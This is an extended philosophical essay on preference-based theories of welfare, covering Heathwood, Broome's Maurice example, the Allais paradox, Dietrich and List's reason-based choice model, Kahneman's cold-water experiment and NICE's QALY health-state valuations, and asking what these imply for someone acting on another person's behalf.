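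Heathwood's own position is the most interesting of the three for the question of acting on someone's behalf, because he gives up the claim that desires provide reasons but still gives desires a central place. He is inclined to think that what benefits a person is getting what she wants. This theory of welfare is attractive because it makes the person an authority on her own good. She may know less than her doctor about what will satisfy her, but what counts as her doing well is determined by what she cares about, not by a list of goods that are alien to her. Heathwood argues that someone can accept this theory without believing that desires provide reasons, though it is natural to suppose otherwise.

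Heathwood introduces the argument with an example about ice cream. Someone in the mood for chocolate orders it and, if asked to justify her choice, says it was what she wanted. A critic of desire-based reasons can reply that her real reason was that she would enjoy the chocolate more. But Heathwood also holds that to enjoy an experience is to have it while wanting to be having it, so the critic's explanation still seems to depend on desire.

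One of his two answers concerns time. The arguments for desire-based reasons all require a link between a person's reasons and what moves her now, or would move her now after good deliberation. But the desire that makes chocolate enjoyable is one she will have while eating it. In Parfit's example, a smoker doesn't care about her further future and no information would make her care, so on a desire-based theory she has no reason to stop. If her future suffering gives her a reason to stop today, she has that reason whatever she now cares about.

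The other answer is that desire is only part of what provides the reason. Suppose that knowledge is good for us, and that this gives us reason to acquire it. Knowing something requires that it be true, yet nobody concludes that we have reason to make things true. Heathwood says that the reason to choose chocolate similarly comes from the combination of a taste and a simultaneous desire for that taste. The desire alone is arbitrary, since there is no more reason to want chocolate than vanilla, but the combination isn't, because it is a good state to be in.

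Welfare works the same way on Heathwood's view. Richard Brandt described a six-year-old who wants to celebrate his fiftieth birthday on a roller coaster. If he no longer wants this when the birthday comes, people planning it for his benefit need not consider the childhood wish. Heathwood concludes that satisfying a desire benefits someone only if she still has the desire when she gets what she wanted. Since our acts affect only the future, whether an act does any good always depends on the desires people have later.

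This defends the satisfaction of desires against the argument about arbitrariness by asserting that satisfied desires are good for people, which is an explicitly normative theory. It also changes the role of survey data. A survey can record only what people want at the time, and on Heathwood's view that is at best evidence of what they will want when the policy takes effect. The view also implies that if the radio man still wants the radio on once it is on, he has a satisfied desire and something good has happened to him. A defender who finds this absurd can adopt the restriction that Smithies and Weiss proposed and count only desires that involve feelings of attraction, but that is a further judgement about which desires matter.

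A less fanciful worry about the theory is that if a person benefits from wanting something and getting it, one can produce the benefit by supplying either the thing or the desire. A nursing home that serves porridge every morning could instead cook what its residents want, or it could train them to want porridge just as strongly. Judged only by satisfied desires, the breakfasts would be equally good. A director who objected to the training would have to appeal to something else, such as the residents' right to decide what they eat.

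## A holiday choice and the Allais lotteries: deciding which outcomes count as the same

The director of the nursing home could also state her objection in terms of preferences. She could say that eating porridge from a lifelong taste and eating it after training are different outcomes, and that the residents would prefer the first. A defender of preferences made the same move in Ben's case by including his promise in the description of the visit. Whenever a ranking seems to leave something out, one can describe the options more finely and rank them again. Philosophers use the term "outcome individuation" for deciding whether two outcomes count as the same. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome argued that some of these decisions require judging which preferences are reasonable.

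In Broome's example, a man called Maurice is planning a holiday. Given a choice between staying at home and visiting Rome, he prefers to stay at home. Between Rome and mountaineering, he prefers Rome. But between mountaineering and staying at home, he prefers mountaineering. In the version of the story in Mamou's (2018) *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, Maurice would enjoy looking cultured by choosing Rome over the mountains, but he would look like a coward if he refused the mountains and stayed at home.

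With the outcomes labelled H, R and M, Maurice's preferences are H ≻ R, R ≻ M and M ≻ H, where ≻ means "is preferred to". These preferences form a cycle, so no utility function can represent them. Such a function would have to satisfy u(H) > u(R) > u(M) > u(H), which makes u(H) greater than itself.

Now split staying home into two outcomes, H₁ when the alternative was Rome and H₂ after refusing the mountains. The same three preferences become H₁ ≻ R, R ≻ M and M ≻ H₂, which give the ordering H₁ ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H₂, represented by the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1. Maurice would make the same choices as before, but his preferences are now consistent.

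The description also affects whether a travel agent could exploit Maurice as the dealer exploited the stamp collector. Suppose Maurice is at home, and the agent charges £10 for each change of plan. He pays to go mountaineering, pays again to switch to Rome, and is then offered his home back for another £10. If home is a single outcome, he accepts and ends up where he started, £30 poorer. But if he thinks that a man who could have gone mountaineering and ended up at home is a coward, the last swap would give him H₂, which he ranks below Rome, so he refuses it and has paid £20 for a trip to Rome.

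The finer description creates a problem for anyone who relies on revealed preference. The new ranking puts H₁ above M, but Maurice can never choose between them, because staying at home becomes H₂ whenever the mountains are available. His choices therefore cannot confirm that part of the ranking.

One might hope to keep home as a single option by giving it an average value. Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory works in this way. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the different ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. If C stands for looking like a coward, then

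Des(H) = P(C given H) × Des(H and C) + P(not C given H) × Des(H and not C).

Suppose the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 also measure how strongly Maurice feels, and that C and not-C are equally likely if he stays at home. Staying at home then has a desirability of 2.5, between Rome at 3 and mountaineering at 2. This ranking is consistent, but an assistant who used it would send Maurice to Rome when he would rather stay at home, and leave him at home when he would rather climb. Mamou concludes that Jeffrey's theory doesn't settle whether Maurice is rational, because we still have to decide what he was really evaluating.

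### The Allais lotteries

Maurice knows what he will get from each option, but in 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais raised a similar difficulty for choices that involve risk. Allais was challenging expected utility theory, which values a lottery by multiplying the utility of each prize by its probability and adding the results. In this theory the sizes of the gaps between utilities matter, whereas only their order mattered in Maurice's holiday ranking.

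Imagine an urn with 100 numbered balls, from which someone will draw one. The prizes are in millions of French francs.

| Lottery | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| q₁ | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| p₂ | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| q₂ | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The first choice is between p₁, which pays 100 million for certain, and q₁, which offers a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between p₂, which offers an 11% chance of 100 million, and q₂, which offers a 10% chance of 500 million. Allais thought that a prudent person could reasonably choose p₁ and then q₂. In the first choice she can have a fortune for certain, and she may not want to take even a small risk of losing it. In the second she will probably get nothing whichever lottery she chooses, so she may as well try for the larger prize.

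No utility function allows this pair of choices, as a few lines of algebra show.

1. Preferring p₁ to q₁ means that u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100) + 0.01u(0).
2. Subtracting 0.89u(100) from both sides gives 0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0).
3. Adding 0.89u(0) to both sides gives 0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0) > 0.10u(500) + 0.90u(0).
4. The left side is now the expected utility of p₂ and the right side that of q₂, so she must prefer p₂ to q₂. But she prefers q₂.

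The conflict comes from the last column of the table. Within each pair, the two lotteries pay the same on balls 12 to 100, and without that column the two choices look identical. The "sure-thing principle", one of the axioms behind expected utility, implies that a prize two options share in some circumstances should not affect the choice between them.

The contradiction disappears if "nothing, after giving up a certain hundred million" is a separate outcome, 0*, which replaces 0 on ball 11 in q₁ but not in q₂. The first preference now requires 0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0*), and the second requires 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(100). Both can hold if u(0*) is far enough below u(0). For example, if u(0) = 0, u(100) = 10, u(500) = 12 and u(0*) = −20, then p₁ is worth 10 and q₁ is worth 9.9, while p₂ is worth 1.1 and q₂ is worth 1.2.

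With those values for the money prizes, u(0*) must be below −10, so losing after giving up a certain fortune must be worse than an ordinary loss by more than the difference in utility between 100 million and nothing. Other values would require a smaller gap, and we can't infer its size from the two choices alone.

Allais thought that his prudent chooser was reasonable and the axiom was wrong, so he did not want to rescue the axiom this way. According to Mongin's *The Allais paradox* (2019), Allais proposed the example as a normative argument about "the rational man", although later economists mostly treated it as evidence about how real people choose. Someone could take a similar view of Maurice by counting staying home as a single outcome and denying that rational preferences must always be transitive.

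### Broome's dilemma

Dividing outcomes is a suspiciously easy way to save an axiom. Discussing the Allais lotteries in 1968, the decision theorist Howard Raiffa complained that "no longer is zero the same as zero". The problem is clearest with preferences nobody would try to excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone choosing between boxes of Christmas ornaments, each containing a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers the first box to the second because of its red ball, the second to the third because of its green ball, and the third to the first because of its blue ball.

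Her cycle can be removed in the same way as Maurice's. The three boxes become six outcomes, such as "the first box when she could have had the second" and "the first box when she could have had the third". Each outcome appears in only one of her three comparisons, so her preferences can't form a cycle. The same method would make even someone who chose by tossing a coin consistent. Broome asked, "Where will it all end?" If any difference can separate outcomes, no pattern of choices can violate transitivity.

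The alternative is to say that some differences don't count. Under Broome's principle of individuation by justifiers, two outcomes are distinct when some difference between them makes it rational to prefer one, and otherwise they are the same outcome. His second version allows any distinction but requires people to be indifferent between outcomes unless the difference between them justifies a preference.

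Suppose that looking like a coward is no reason to prefer H₁ to H₂. On the first version, they are the same outcome, so the original cycle returns. On the second, Maurice ought to be indifferent between them, but he chooses H₁ over R, R over M and M over H₂, so his preferences can't be transitive if he is indifferent. On both versions, then, deciding whether Maurice is consistent requires first deciding whether the appearance of cowardice is worth caring about.

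Broome directed the argument at followers of David Hume, who wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the end of the world to a scratch on one's finger. Moderate Humeans hold that preferences can be irrational only if they are inconsistent with each other or rest on false beliefs. They cannot accept either of Broome's principles, because both make some preferences irrational on their own. But without any such principle, the requirement of consistency rules out no preferences. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), which Mamou quotes, Broome concluded that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

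Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, point out that "makes it rational" is ambiguous. In a thin sense, a preference is rational if it coheres with the person's other desires and beliefs, whatever those are. In a thick sense, the desires themselves must be justifiable, so we would have to ask whether Maurice is right to worry about looking like a coward. They think decision theory should use the thin sense. But a Humean could accept Broome's principle in the thin sense without giving up any part of their view, so Broome's argument needs the thick one.

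Judging which differences count is often so easy that people don't notice doing it. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, respondents are told that a disease is expected to kill 600 people. Most prefer a programme that will certainly save 200 to one with a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the same programmes are described by the number who will die, most prefer the gamble to the certain death of 400. Mamou observes that these answers are inconsistent only if "being saved" and "not dying" describe the same outcome.

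A health minister who treated two descriptions of the same programme as different options would find the public consistent, but she wouldn't know which programme to run, because the public's ranking would reverse with the wording. Hardly anyone would object if she ruled that the wording made no difference. Her ruling is still a view about what matters, and people could reasonably dispute a similar ruling about Maurice's cowardice.

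### Letting the person decide

A less demanding reply to Broome lets Maurice decide which differences count. On this principle, which the philosopher Lara Buchak drew from James Dreier's work, two outcomes are different if and only if the person actually prefers one to the other. Dreier wrote in *Rational preference* (1996) that Humeanism "has very strong attractions", and he wanted to save it from Broome's dilemma. He thought Broome's solution constrained people too much, since Maurice may have his own reasons for his three preferences.

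Dreier tests Maurice's preferences by asking him about the comparison he can never face in practice. If he would rather stay at home, with only Rome as the alternative, than go mountaineering, he cares about what he turns down, and his preferences are rational. If he hadn't noticed the cycle, or had noticed it but didn't care about what he turned down, his preferences are irrational.

Whether this makes the principle empty again depends on what counts as evidence of caring. If only choices count, it does, since one could infer from the woman's choices of ornaments that she cares which box she turned down. But if one can ask her and she says she doesn't care, there are still only three outcomes and her preferences are still cyclic. The principle can therefore detect preferences that are inconsistent by a person's own standards, but it doesn't rule out sincerely caring about something pointless.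 For example, a theatregoer who wants the aisle seat only when the clerk mentions it second has consistent preferences, provided that the order really matters to him.

So Dreier's approach avoids Broome's strongest conclusion. An assistant can describe Maurice's options by what matters to Maurice, without deciding whether it ought to matter. But the assistant must still adopt the rule that his concerns determine which outcomes are different, which is a modest normative theory. The assistant also needs information that the original three preferences didn't contain.

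Getting that information is harder than Dreier's test suggests. Mamou imagines Mauricette, who has the same three preferences as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves cities, so she prefers Rome to the mountains. But she gets homesick in Rome if she could have stayed at home, so she prefers home to Rome. In her case, Rome should be split into two outcomes, not home. She never prefers staying at home to mountaineering, whatever else is on offer, so she fails Dreier's test even though her preferences seem as reasonable as Maurice's.

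Dreier could repair the test by asking about every option in every pairing, but the number of questions would grow quickly. If an option counts as a new outcome for each alternative it is paired with, three options become six outcomes and fifteen pairs, while ten options become 90 outcomes and 4,005 pairs. Most of those pairs are choices nobody could face. Mamou also objects that the test puts the burden of proof on Maurice, who would have to evaluate imaginary choices before he could describe a real one.

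Some people couldn't say which outcomes they distinguish, even if they had the patience to try. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that asking someone facing the Allais lotteries whether she distinguishes winning nothing in q₁ from winning nothing in q₂ would help. She may say that she avoided q₁ because she would have regretted losing, but regret can influence preferences in several ways, and not all of them require her to treat the two outcomes as different. Baccelli and Mongin still rank this principle above Broome's, and would fall back on his when nobody can ask the person and the reason for her choice is obvious.

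Philip Pettit, who holds that preferences rest on properties, proposed distinguishing outcomes by the properties that the person desires or wants to avoid. For example, a man may want to see a film and also not want to, because going would disappoint his mother. Decision theory, which starts from attitudes to prospects, must therefore rely on our ordinary understanding of people to tell when two prospects are the same. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that this differs much from asking what the person prefers, since the properties are simply the reasons for the preference. In practice, though, knowing which properties matter to someone spares an assistant many questions. Once it knows that Maurice dreads looking like a coward, it can guess what he would think of a beach holiday taken to avoid the mountains, whereas with only a list of finely described outcomes it would have to ask him.

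Mamou also defends the Humean by separating the choice of a description from the assessment of preferences. Anyone who presents a decision problem assumes that the description includes everything the person cares about. Maurice can claim this for the description with one kind of home or for the description with two, but not for both. He is irrational if the first is right and consistent if the second is. Decision theory applies only after somebody has chosen the description, so the Humean can leave that choice to a separate theory of representation. This is a fair defence of the Humean as a decision theorist, but Mamou admits that Humeanism might still fail in the separate theory. And a travel agent acting for Maurice can't only assess his preferences, because she needs a description before she can apply any axiom.

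### Whether regret explains the Allais choices

Baccelli and Mongin mainly object that people who redescribe outcomes rarely work out what the redescription implies. The usual reason for treating "nothing" as different outcomes in the Allais lotteries is regret. Decision theorists model regret by comparing what a person got with what the other option would have paid on the same draw. If she chooses q₁ and draws ball 11, she gets nothing and would have had 100 million from p₁. The same is true if she chooses q₂ over p₂, so on this model she has as much to regret in the second case as in the first. The cautious option can also cause regret, because if she draws one of balls 1 to 10 she gets 100 million and would have had 500 million from the other option.

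One rule for avoiding regret is to choose the option whose worst regret is smallest. With the utilities used earlier, the worst regret from either cautious lottery is 12 − 10 = 2, and the worst from either bold one is 10 − 0 = 10. The rule therefore selects the cautious lotteries, p₁ and p₂, which is a consistent pair but not the one Allais defended.

Disappointment explains the choices better, because it depends on how the result compares with what other draws from the same lottery would have paid. The average prize is 139 million in q₁ and only 50 million in q₂, so winning nothing is more disappointing in q₁. Baccelli and Mongin find that a theory of disappointment can produce Allais's pair of choices, but only by violating the sure-thing principle, since how she feels about ball 11 now depends on what the other balls would have paid. The usual kind of regret theory satisfies the principle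 but cannot produce the choices. Baccelli and Mongin also object that treating the two ways of winning nothing as different outcomes saves the principle in a trivial way, because the principle then no longer applies to the pair of choices and so neither forbids nor supports them.

The calculation about regret doesn't rule out the label "nothing, after giving up a certain hundred million", because only the first choice offers certainty. But the label just puts Allais's own reason, that certainty has a special importance, into the name of a prize. In a 2022 reply to Baccelli and Mongin, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says that he would try to keep the simple expected utility rule and constrain the utility function instead. He notes that *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* (Mongin and Baccelli 2020) called such models of regret "utterly unpractical", and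 he allows that this may be right. For some purposes it may be more convenient to define utility over material goods alone and revise the rule.

The choice between the two methods matters more to a financial adviser than to a theorist, who can translate some models from one method into the other. If the adviser's client prefers p₁ and q₂, she can't tell from the lottery tables alone how to respond. She may count his dread of losing a certain fortune as part of what he stands to lose, and buy him p₁. Or she may see the dread as a passing feeling that he wouldn't want to guide his savings, and try to talk him out of one of the two choices.

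### Cake, tea and cocaine

Amartya Sen's examples involve no risk and test a condition even simpler than transitivity. If someone chooses y when x, y and z are available, she should still choose y when z is removed. Decision theorists call this the contraction property, and anyone who always picks the highest option on a fixed ranking with no ties satisfies it.

In Sen's first example, a guest offered three pieces of cake, where x is the smallest and z the largest, takes y. When only x and y are on the plate, she takes x. Like Erna with the last apple, she is apparently being polite by not taking the largest piece, which is y when z is absent. In his second example, a woman accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea. When he offers her a choice of tea or cocaine, she decides not to go at all, because she has learned something about his house from the extra option.

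In both cases, the menu of available options changes what the options mean, and they can be redescribed to reflect this. The cake y becomes "the middle piece" on one plate and "the largest piece" on the other, and the second invitation becomes one to "tea in a house where people take cocaine". Sen himself concluded instead that being rational involves more than satisfying formal conditions on choice.

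Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura handle the cake example more systematically. For each menu S, they let f(S) be the set of options that a norm forbids, and the guest chooses from the rest. With three pieces on the plate, politeness forbids z, and she takes y, the larger of the other two. With two pieces, it forbids y and leaves x. Once the norm is stated, her choices fit a simple preference for more cake. Baccelli and Mongin credit this approach with connecting the example to a proper theory, but they note that the contraction property again holds only because it doesn't apply, since the norm forbids y on the smaller plate.

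The two examples look alike in the choice data, but someone acting for the chooser should treat them differently. Suppose that the host's brother knows about the cocaine and is answering invitations for the woman. He should decline the first one, which she would have accepted only because she didn't know about the cocaine. Now suppose that he is serving cake to the polite guest. If he copies her choices, he gives her the smaller piece. But her politeness is about what she takes for herself, and she can eat the largest piece with a clear conscience if someone else serves it to her. A finer description could capture this too, by distinguishing cake she takes from cake she is given, but the brother has to understand why she holds back in order to write it.

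### A model that includes the reasons

Franz Dietrich and Christian List built such reasons into the formal theory. In the model they propose in *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (2013), a person's preferences follow from the reasons that motivate her and how she weighs them.

In the model, a reason is a proposition that is true of some alternatives and false of others. M is the set of reasons that motivate the person at a given time, and M(x) is the set of those reasons that are true of alternative x. A weighing relation, ≥, ranks sets of reasons. The person prefers x to y, or is indifferent between them, exactly when M(x) ≥ M(y).

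Dietrich and List illustrate this with a voter who has two possible reasons for preferring a health policy, that it makes care available to everyone and that it is cheap for her. Suppose she ranks having both reasons first, universal care alone second, cheapness alone third and neither last. If both reasons motivate her, she prefers expensive universal care to cheap care that excludes others. If only cheapness motivates her, she prefers the cheap care. This ranking, her weighing relation, is the same in both cases, so the model can explain how deliberation changes her mind by making her attend to a further reason.

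They prove that, under a mild assumption about which sets of reasons can motivate someone, a weighing relation of this kind exists if and only if her preferences meet two conditions. She must be indifferent between two alternatives whenever exactly the same motivating reasons are true of both. And if a new reason comes to motivate her but is true of neither alternative, her preference between them must not change. For example, coming to care about whether dinner includes Bordeaux shouldn't affect her choice between two dinners without wine.

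Applying the model to Maurice requires a reason for him to prefer home to Rome, which is missing from the story. Suppose the reason is that home is restful, and that restfulness has a weight of 3, looking cultured a weight of 2 and looking like a coward a weight of −4. Suppose also that no reason in the model applies to mountaineering, which therefore scores 0. If home is split in two, H₁ scores 3, Rome 2, the mountains 0 and H₂ −1. The ranking is again H₁ ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H₂, but now H₂ comes last because looking like a coward outweighs the restfulness of home.

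The model can also treat staying home as a single outcome, because Dietrich and List allow the menu to affect which reasons motivate a person. Suppose "it is the timid option" is true of home and has a weight of −4, but motivates Maurice only when the mountains are available. He then chooses home over Rome by 3 to 2, Rome over the mountains by 2 to 0, and the mountains over home by 0 to −1. His choices form a cycle although the weights never change. When all three holidays are available, he chooses Rome, a choice that the original cycle did not determine.

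This flexibility could also make the model empty. If a menu could make any reason motivating, the model could fit any set of choices, since one could suppose that each menu activates a special reason for whatever the person picked. To avoid this, someone has to find out which reasons actually move Maurice, and when, as Dreier's test also required.

The model can even account for choices that look like plain mistakes. Dietrich and List describe a buyer comparing a fast, big Hummer, a fast, green Beetle and a big, green hybrid. If only the features that distinguish two cars motivate him, he may choose in a cycle, taking the Beetle over the hybrid for its speed, the hybrid over the Hummer because it is green, and the Hummer over the Beetle for its size. His position is much like that of the woman with the ornaments. If there were also a car with each feature alone and a car with none, a single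 ranking of all the cars that took account of every feature would force him to rank speed, size and greenness consistently. As things are, the model explains his cycle without showing that it is reasonable.

Dietrich and List say that the reasons that motivate a person need not be normative reasons. A politician may support invading a country because the invasion would bring cheap oil. The model can represent that preference, but they deny that cheap oil justifies the invasion. The same mathematics can describe the preferences someone ought to have, if normative reasons replace motivating ones. But the formal analysis doesn't settle which reasons are right or how to weigh them, and Dietrich and List leave both to the user's normative theory. The analysis does help people who disagree find out whether they recognise different reasons or weigh the same reasons differently, which their rankings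 alone would not show.

Suppose that Maurice's travel agent knows his ranking, H₁ ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H₂, and wants to serve him well. He most prefers staying at home with Rome as the only alternative, so she could hide the mountaineering brochure and let him turn down Rome. This gives him what he most wants if he is worried only about how he looks to others. But if he wants to be brave, she has taken away his chance to be, and he would have good reason to be angry if he found out. She could ask him which it is, but she would have to mention the mountains. Even if he says that he cares only about appearances, she still has to decide whether that is a good enough reason to keep the brochure from him.

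## Cold water and health states: measuring choices or measuring experience

Maurice's travel agent could learn the reasons for his ranking only by asking him. Sometimes an observer also has a record of how each option felt to the person at the time, and this record can conflict with the person's choice. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) produced such a conflict in a cold-water experiment, reported in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*.

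The subjects were 32 male students. In the short trial, a student held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds, which is moderately painful. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while hidden pumps warmed the water to about 15°C. This still hurt, but for most students distinctly less. The order of the trials varied, and nobody told the students how the two would differ. They expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32, or 69%, chose the long one.

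During each trial the students turned a dial to show their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds the average reading was 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long one, so the two were about equally bad up to that point. In the last half-minute of the long trial the average fell by 2.65, to about 5.7. The long trial therefore contained all the pain of the short one, plus half a minute of milder pain.

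### Three kinds of utility

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished three meanings of "utility". Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in someone's choice, which is what an economist's utility function represents. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels while the person lives through it, which is closer to what Jeremy Bentham meant by the word. Remembered utility is how good or bad the episode seems afterwards.

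Experienced utility ranks the two trials by adding up the discomfort of each moment. If d(t) is the discomfort t seconds into a trial, the totals are

Short trial: ∫₀⁶⁰ d(t) dt

Long trial: ∫₀⁹⁰ d(t) dt = ∫₀⁶⁰ d(t) dt + ∫₆₀⁹⁰ d(t) dt.

The first minute is the same in both trials, and the extra half-minute of the long trial still hurts, so the long trial has the larger total discomfort. As a rough approximation, suppose discomfort rises steadily from 0 to 8.4 during the first minute and then falls steadily to 5.7. The short trial's total is ½ × 60 × 8.4 = 252. The extra half-minute adds 30 × 7.05, or about 212, which brings the long trial's total to 464. The long trial is nearly twice as bad by this measure, but it had the higher decision utility for most of the students.

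Remembered utility explains why most students chose the long trial. In earlier studies, people's ratings of a past episode were close to the average of its worst and last moments, and hardly depended on its length. With the same rough figures, this average is 8.4 for the short trial and about 7 for the long one. Differences between the students also fit this pattern. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by two points or more, 17 chose the long trial. Of the other 11, for whom the end was about as bad as the worst moment, six chose the short trial and five chose the long one.

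On average, the students knew that the long trial had lasted longer, but they made little use of this when choosing. Their choices correlated only 0.16 with their judgements of duration, but 0.80 with their judgements of which trial had caused more discomfort overall, and most of them judged the overall discomfort wrongly. After comparing the durations, one student muttered that his choice didn't seem to make much sense.

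### Whether the students made a mistake

Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake, appealing to "temporal monotonicity", the principle that adding painful moments to the end of an episode can only make it worse.

The students broke none of the formal rules for an ordering. Each ranked one of two options above the other, and the experimenters replaced two subjects who gave different answers when asked twice. Someone could also defend the students by redescribing the outcomes, as Maurice did with his two ways of staying at home. Pain that tails off and pain that stops at its worst are different experiences, and a person might prefer the first. Anyone who calls the preference mistaken has to claim that this difference doesn't justify half a minute of extra pain.

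Two points support the verdict. None of the students mentioned any advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile. Kahneman and colleagues also doubt that a student offered a dry towel at 60 seconds would have kept his hand in the slowly warming water. They didn't test this, but few would probably have refused the towel. If so, a student's preference depends on when somebody asks him, and we need a reason to favor his preference in the water over his preference ten minutes later. The obvious reason is that the pain was real and the memory of it hardly matters. This is convincing for a tub of water, but less so for a climber who was cold and frightened for three days and has been glad for forty years that she went.

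Measuring experience also takes more theory than reading a dial. The integral treats a reading of 8 as exactly twice as bad as a reading of 4, gives every second the same weight and ignores their order. A person who would rather get the worst over first rejects the last of these assumptions, and no set of readings could prove her wrong. We can judge the students' choice without the integral because one trial contained the other, but most pairs of experiences aren't related in that way. Comparing an hour of mild toothache with ten minutes of severe cramp requires the integral's stronger assumptions.

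Hospital patients have shown the same neglect of duration. In a study that Kahneman and colleagues describe, people undergoing colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, reported their discomfort every 60 seconds. The procedures lasted between 4 and 69 minutes, but duration had no significant effect on patients' later ratings. Their discomfort at the worst and last moments predicted those ratings well. The doctors and nurses in the room also rated each patient's discomfort, and duration made no difference to their judgements either. So letting someone who watched the procedure decide for the patient doesn't prevent duration from being neglected.

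Donald Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Kahneman later tested a gentler ending in a randomised trial of 682 patients, *Memories of colonoscopy* (2003). For some patients, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for a short time at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. These patients rated the whole procedure as less unpleasant than the others did (4.4 against 4.9 on a ten-point scale) and were somewhat more likely to return for another colonoscopy in the following years. The difference in ratings is small, but a repeat examination can catch a cancer early, so the extra minutes may spare a patient far more suffering than they cause. The students in the cold-water experiment gained no such benefit from choosing the longer trial.

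Kahneman and colleagues had already noticed in 1993 that such a practice would create a problem of consent. If a doctor asks patients beforehand whether they want some extra pain for the sake of a nicer memory, few will agree. Patients who have been through both versions will generally choose the longer one, with the extra pain, and we usually think that a person who has tried both options is the better judge. The usual advice to follow informed preferences doesn't help, because people informed by a description and people informed by experience want different things. Kahneman and colleagues thought there might be no straightforward answer as to which preference has authority.

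### Putting a number on a state of health

Health services face a similar question when they compare treatments. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service on which treatments are worth their cost. It measures the benefits of treatments in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which combine how long people live with how healthy they are. A year in perfect health counts as 1, and a year in poor health usually counts as a fraction.

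NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) explains where the fractions come from. Patients fill in a questionnaire, the EQ-5D-5L, about their problems with mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each of the five questions has five possible answers, so the form can describe 5⁵ = 3,125 states of health. A "value set" converts each state into a number on a scale where perfect health is 1 and being dead is 0.

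Researchers find these numbers using the time trade-off. An interviewer describes a state of health and asks whether the respondent would rather live in it for, say, ten years or in full health for a shorter time. The interviewer then varies the shorter time until the respondent finds the two equally good. If that happens at seven years, the state's value u satisfies 10 × u = 7 × 1, so u is 0.7. A treatment that raises a patient from 0.7 to 0.8 for ten years produces 10 × 0.1 = 1 QALY. If it costs £30,000 more than existing care, its cost per QALY falls within the range of £25,000 to £35,000 that NICE began to apply in 2026.

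The value of 0.7 is a decision utility, so it omits the same information as the Saturday rankings. One respondent gives up three years of life because she dreads the pain. Another dreads it just as much but won't give up a single year, because she wants to see her grandchildren grow up. The second respondent's answer implies a value of 1 for the painful state, the same as for perfect health.

The questionnaire's designers also decided which outcomes and experiences would count before the interviews began. *Full-Stack Alignment* named the choice between measurable outcomes and subjective experiences as one of the assumptions hidden in preference data. Three of the EQ-5D-5L's questions are about what patients can do and two are about how they feel, and the respondents' trade-offs determine how much of one is worth how much of the other. Loneliness has no question of its own, so it counts only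 if it makes a patient anxious or keeps her from her usual activities.

*A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2026) presents the value set that NICE now uses, based on 1,200 interviews with a representative sample of British adults. The respondents valued 102 health states between them, and a statistical model supplied values for the other 3,023. The researchers excluded any value that a respondent later said they would reconsider. This is sensible, but it assumes that second thoughts have more authority than first ones, a normative view of the kind that Gauthier defended at length.

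### Patients and the public

Most of these respondents have never been in the states they are valuing, and people who have been in them often give different answers. In *Whose quality of life?* (2003), Peter Ubel, George Loewenstein and Christopher Jepson cite two studies that found such a gap. In one, the general public valued life on kidney dialysis at 0.39, while dialysis patients valued it at 0.56. In the other, the public valued life with a colostomy at 0.80, while people who had one valued it at 0.92.

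The difference can reverse a funding decision. Suppose two treatments each cost £17,000 per patient. The first gives a dialysis patient one more year of life, on dialysis. The second gives a year of full health to a dialysis patient who would have lived that year anyway.

| Treatment | Cost per QALY with the public's value (0.39) | Cost per QALY with the patients' value (0.56) |
|---|---|---|
| One more year of life on dialysis | £17,000 ÷ 0.39 = £43,600 | £17,000 ÷ 0.56 = £30,400 |
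| One year of full health instead of dialysis | £17,000 ÷ 0.61 = £27,900 | £17,000 ÷ 0.44 = £38,600 |

With an upper limit of £35,000, a health service that asked the public would pay for the second treatment and refuse the first, while one that asked patients would do the opposite. The costs are invented, but for any illness, the better people rate life with it, the more there is to gain from keeping patients alive and the less there is to gain from curing them.

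Patients don't always value a health state more highly than the public does. Brazier, Rowen and colleagues (2017), in *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation*, mention evidence that people who have had mental health problems give such states lower values than the public does. In *Utility Values for Advanced Soft Tissue Sarcoma Health States*, a British study of a rare cancer, people with cancer also gave each state a lower value than other respondents did. Patients and the public also differ in how much weight they give to different health problems. Brazier and colleagues describe a comparison of ratings from 3,376 patients across eight conditions with ratings from 2,997 members of the public. Anxiety and depression lowered the patients' ratings of their own health by more than the public's ratings implied, while pain and poor mobility lowered them by less.

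The economist Paul Dolan concluded from findings like these that health should be valued by asking people in different states of health how they think and feel about their lives. In the 1990s he had modelled the public's answers to produce the value set that NICE used until this year. Slides of his published by the Paul-Martini-Stiftung, a German medical foundation, show that in this set the worst level of pain took 0.386 off the value of a state and the worst level of anxiety or depression only 0.236, apart from a further deduction for having any problem at the worst level. In the slides, Dolan also objects that respondents think about becoming ill rather than being ill, attend to the bad parts and answer out of fear. According to the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, he argues that preferences are a poor guide to future experience and that NICE's method probably leaves mental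 health services underfunded.

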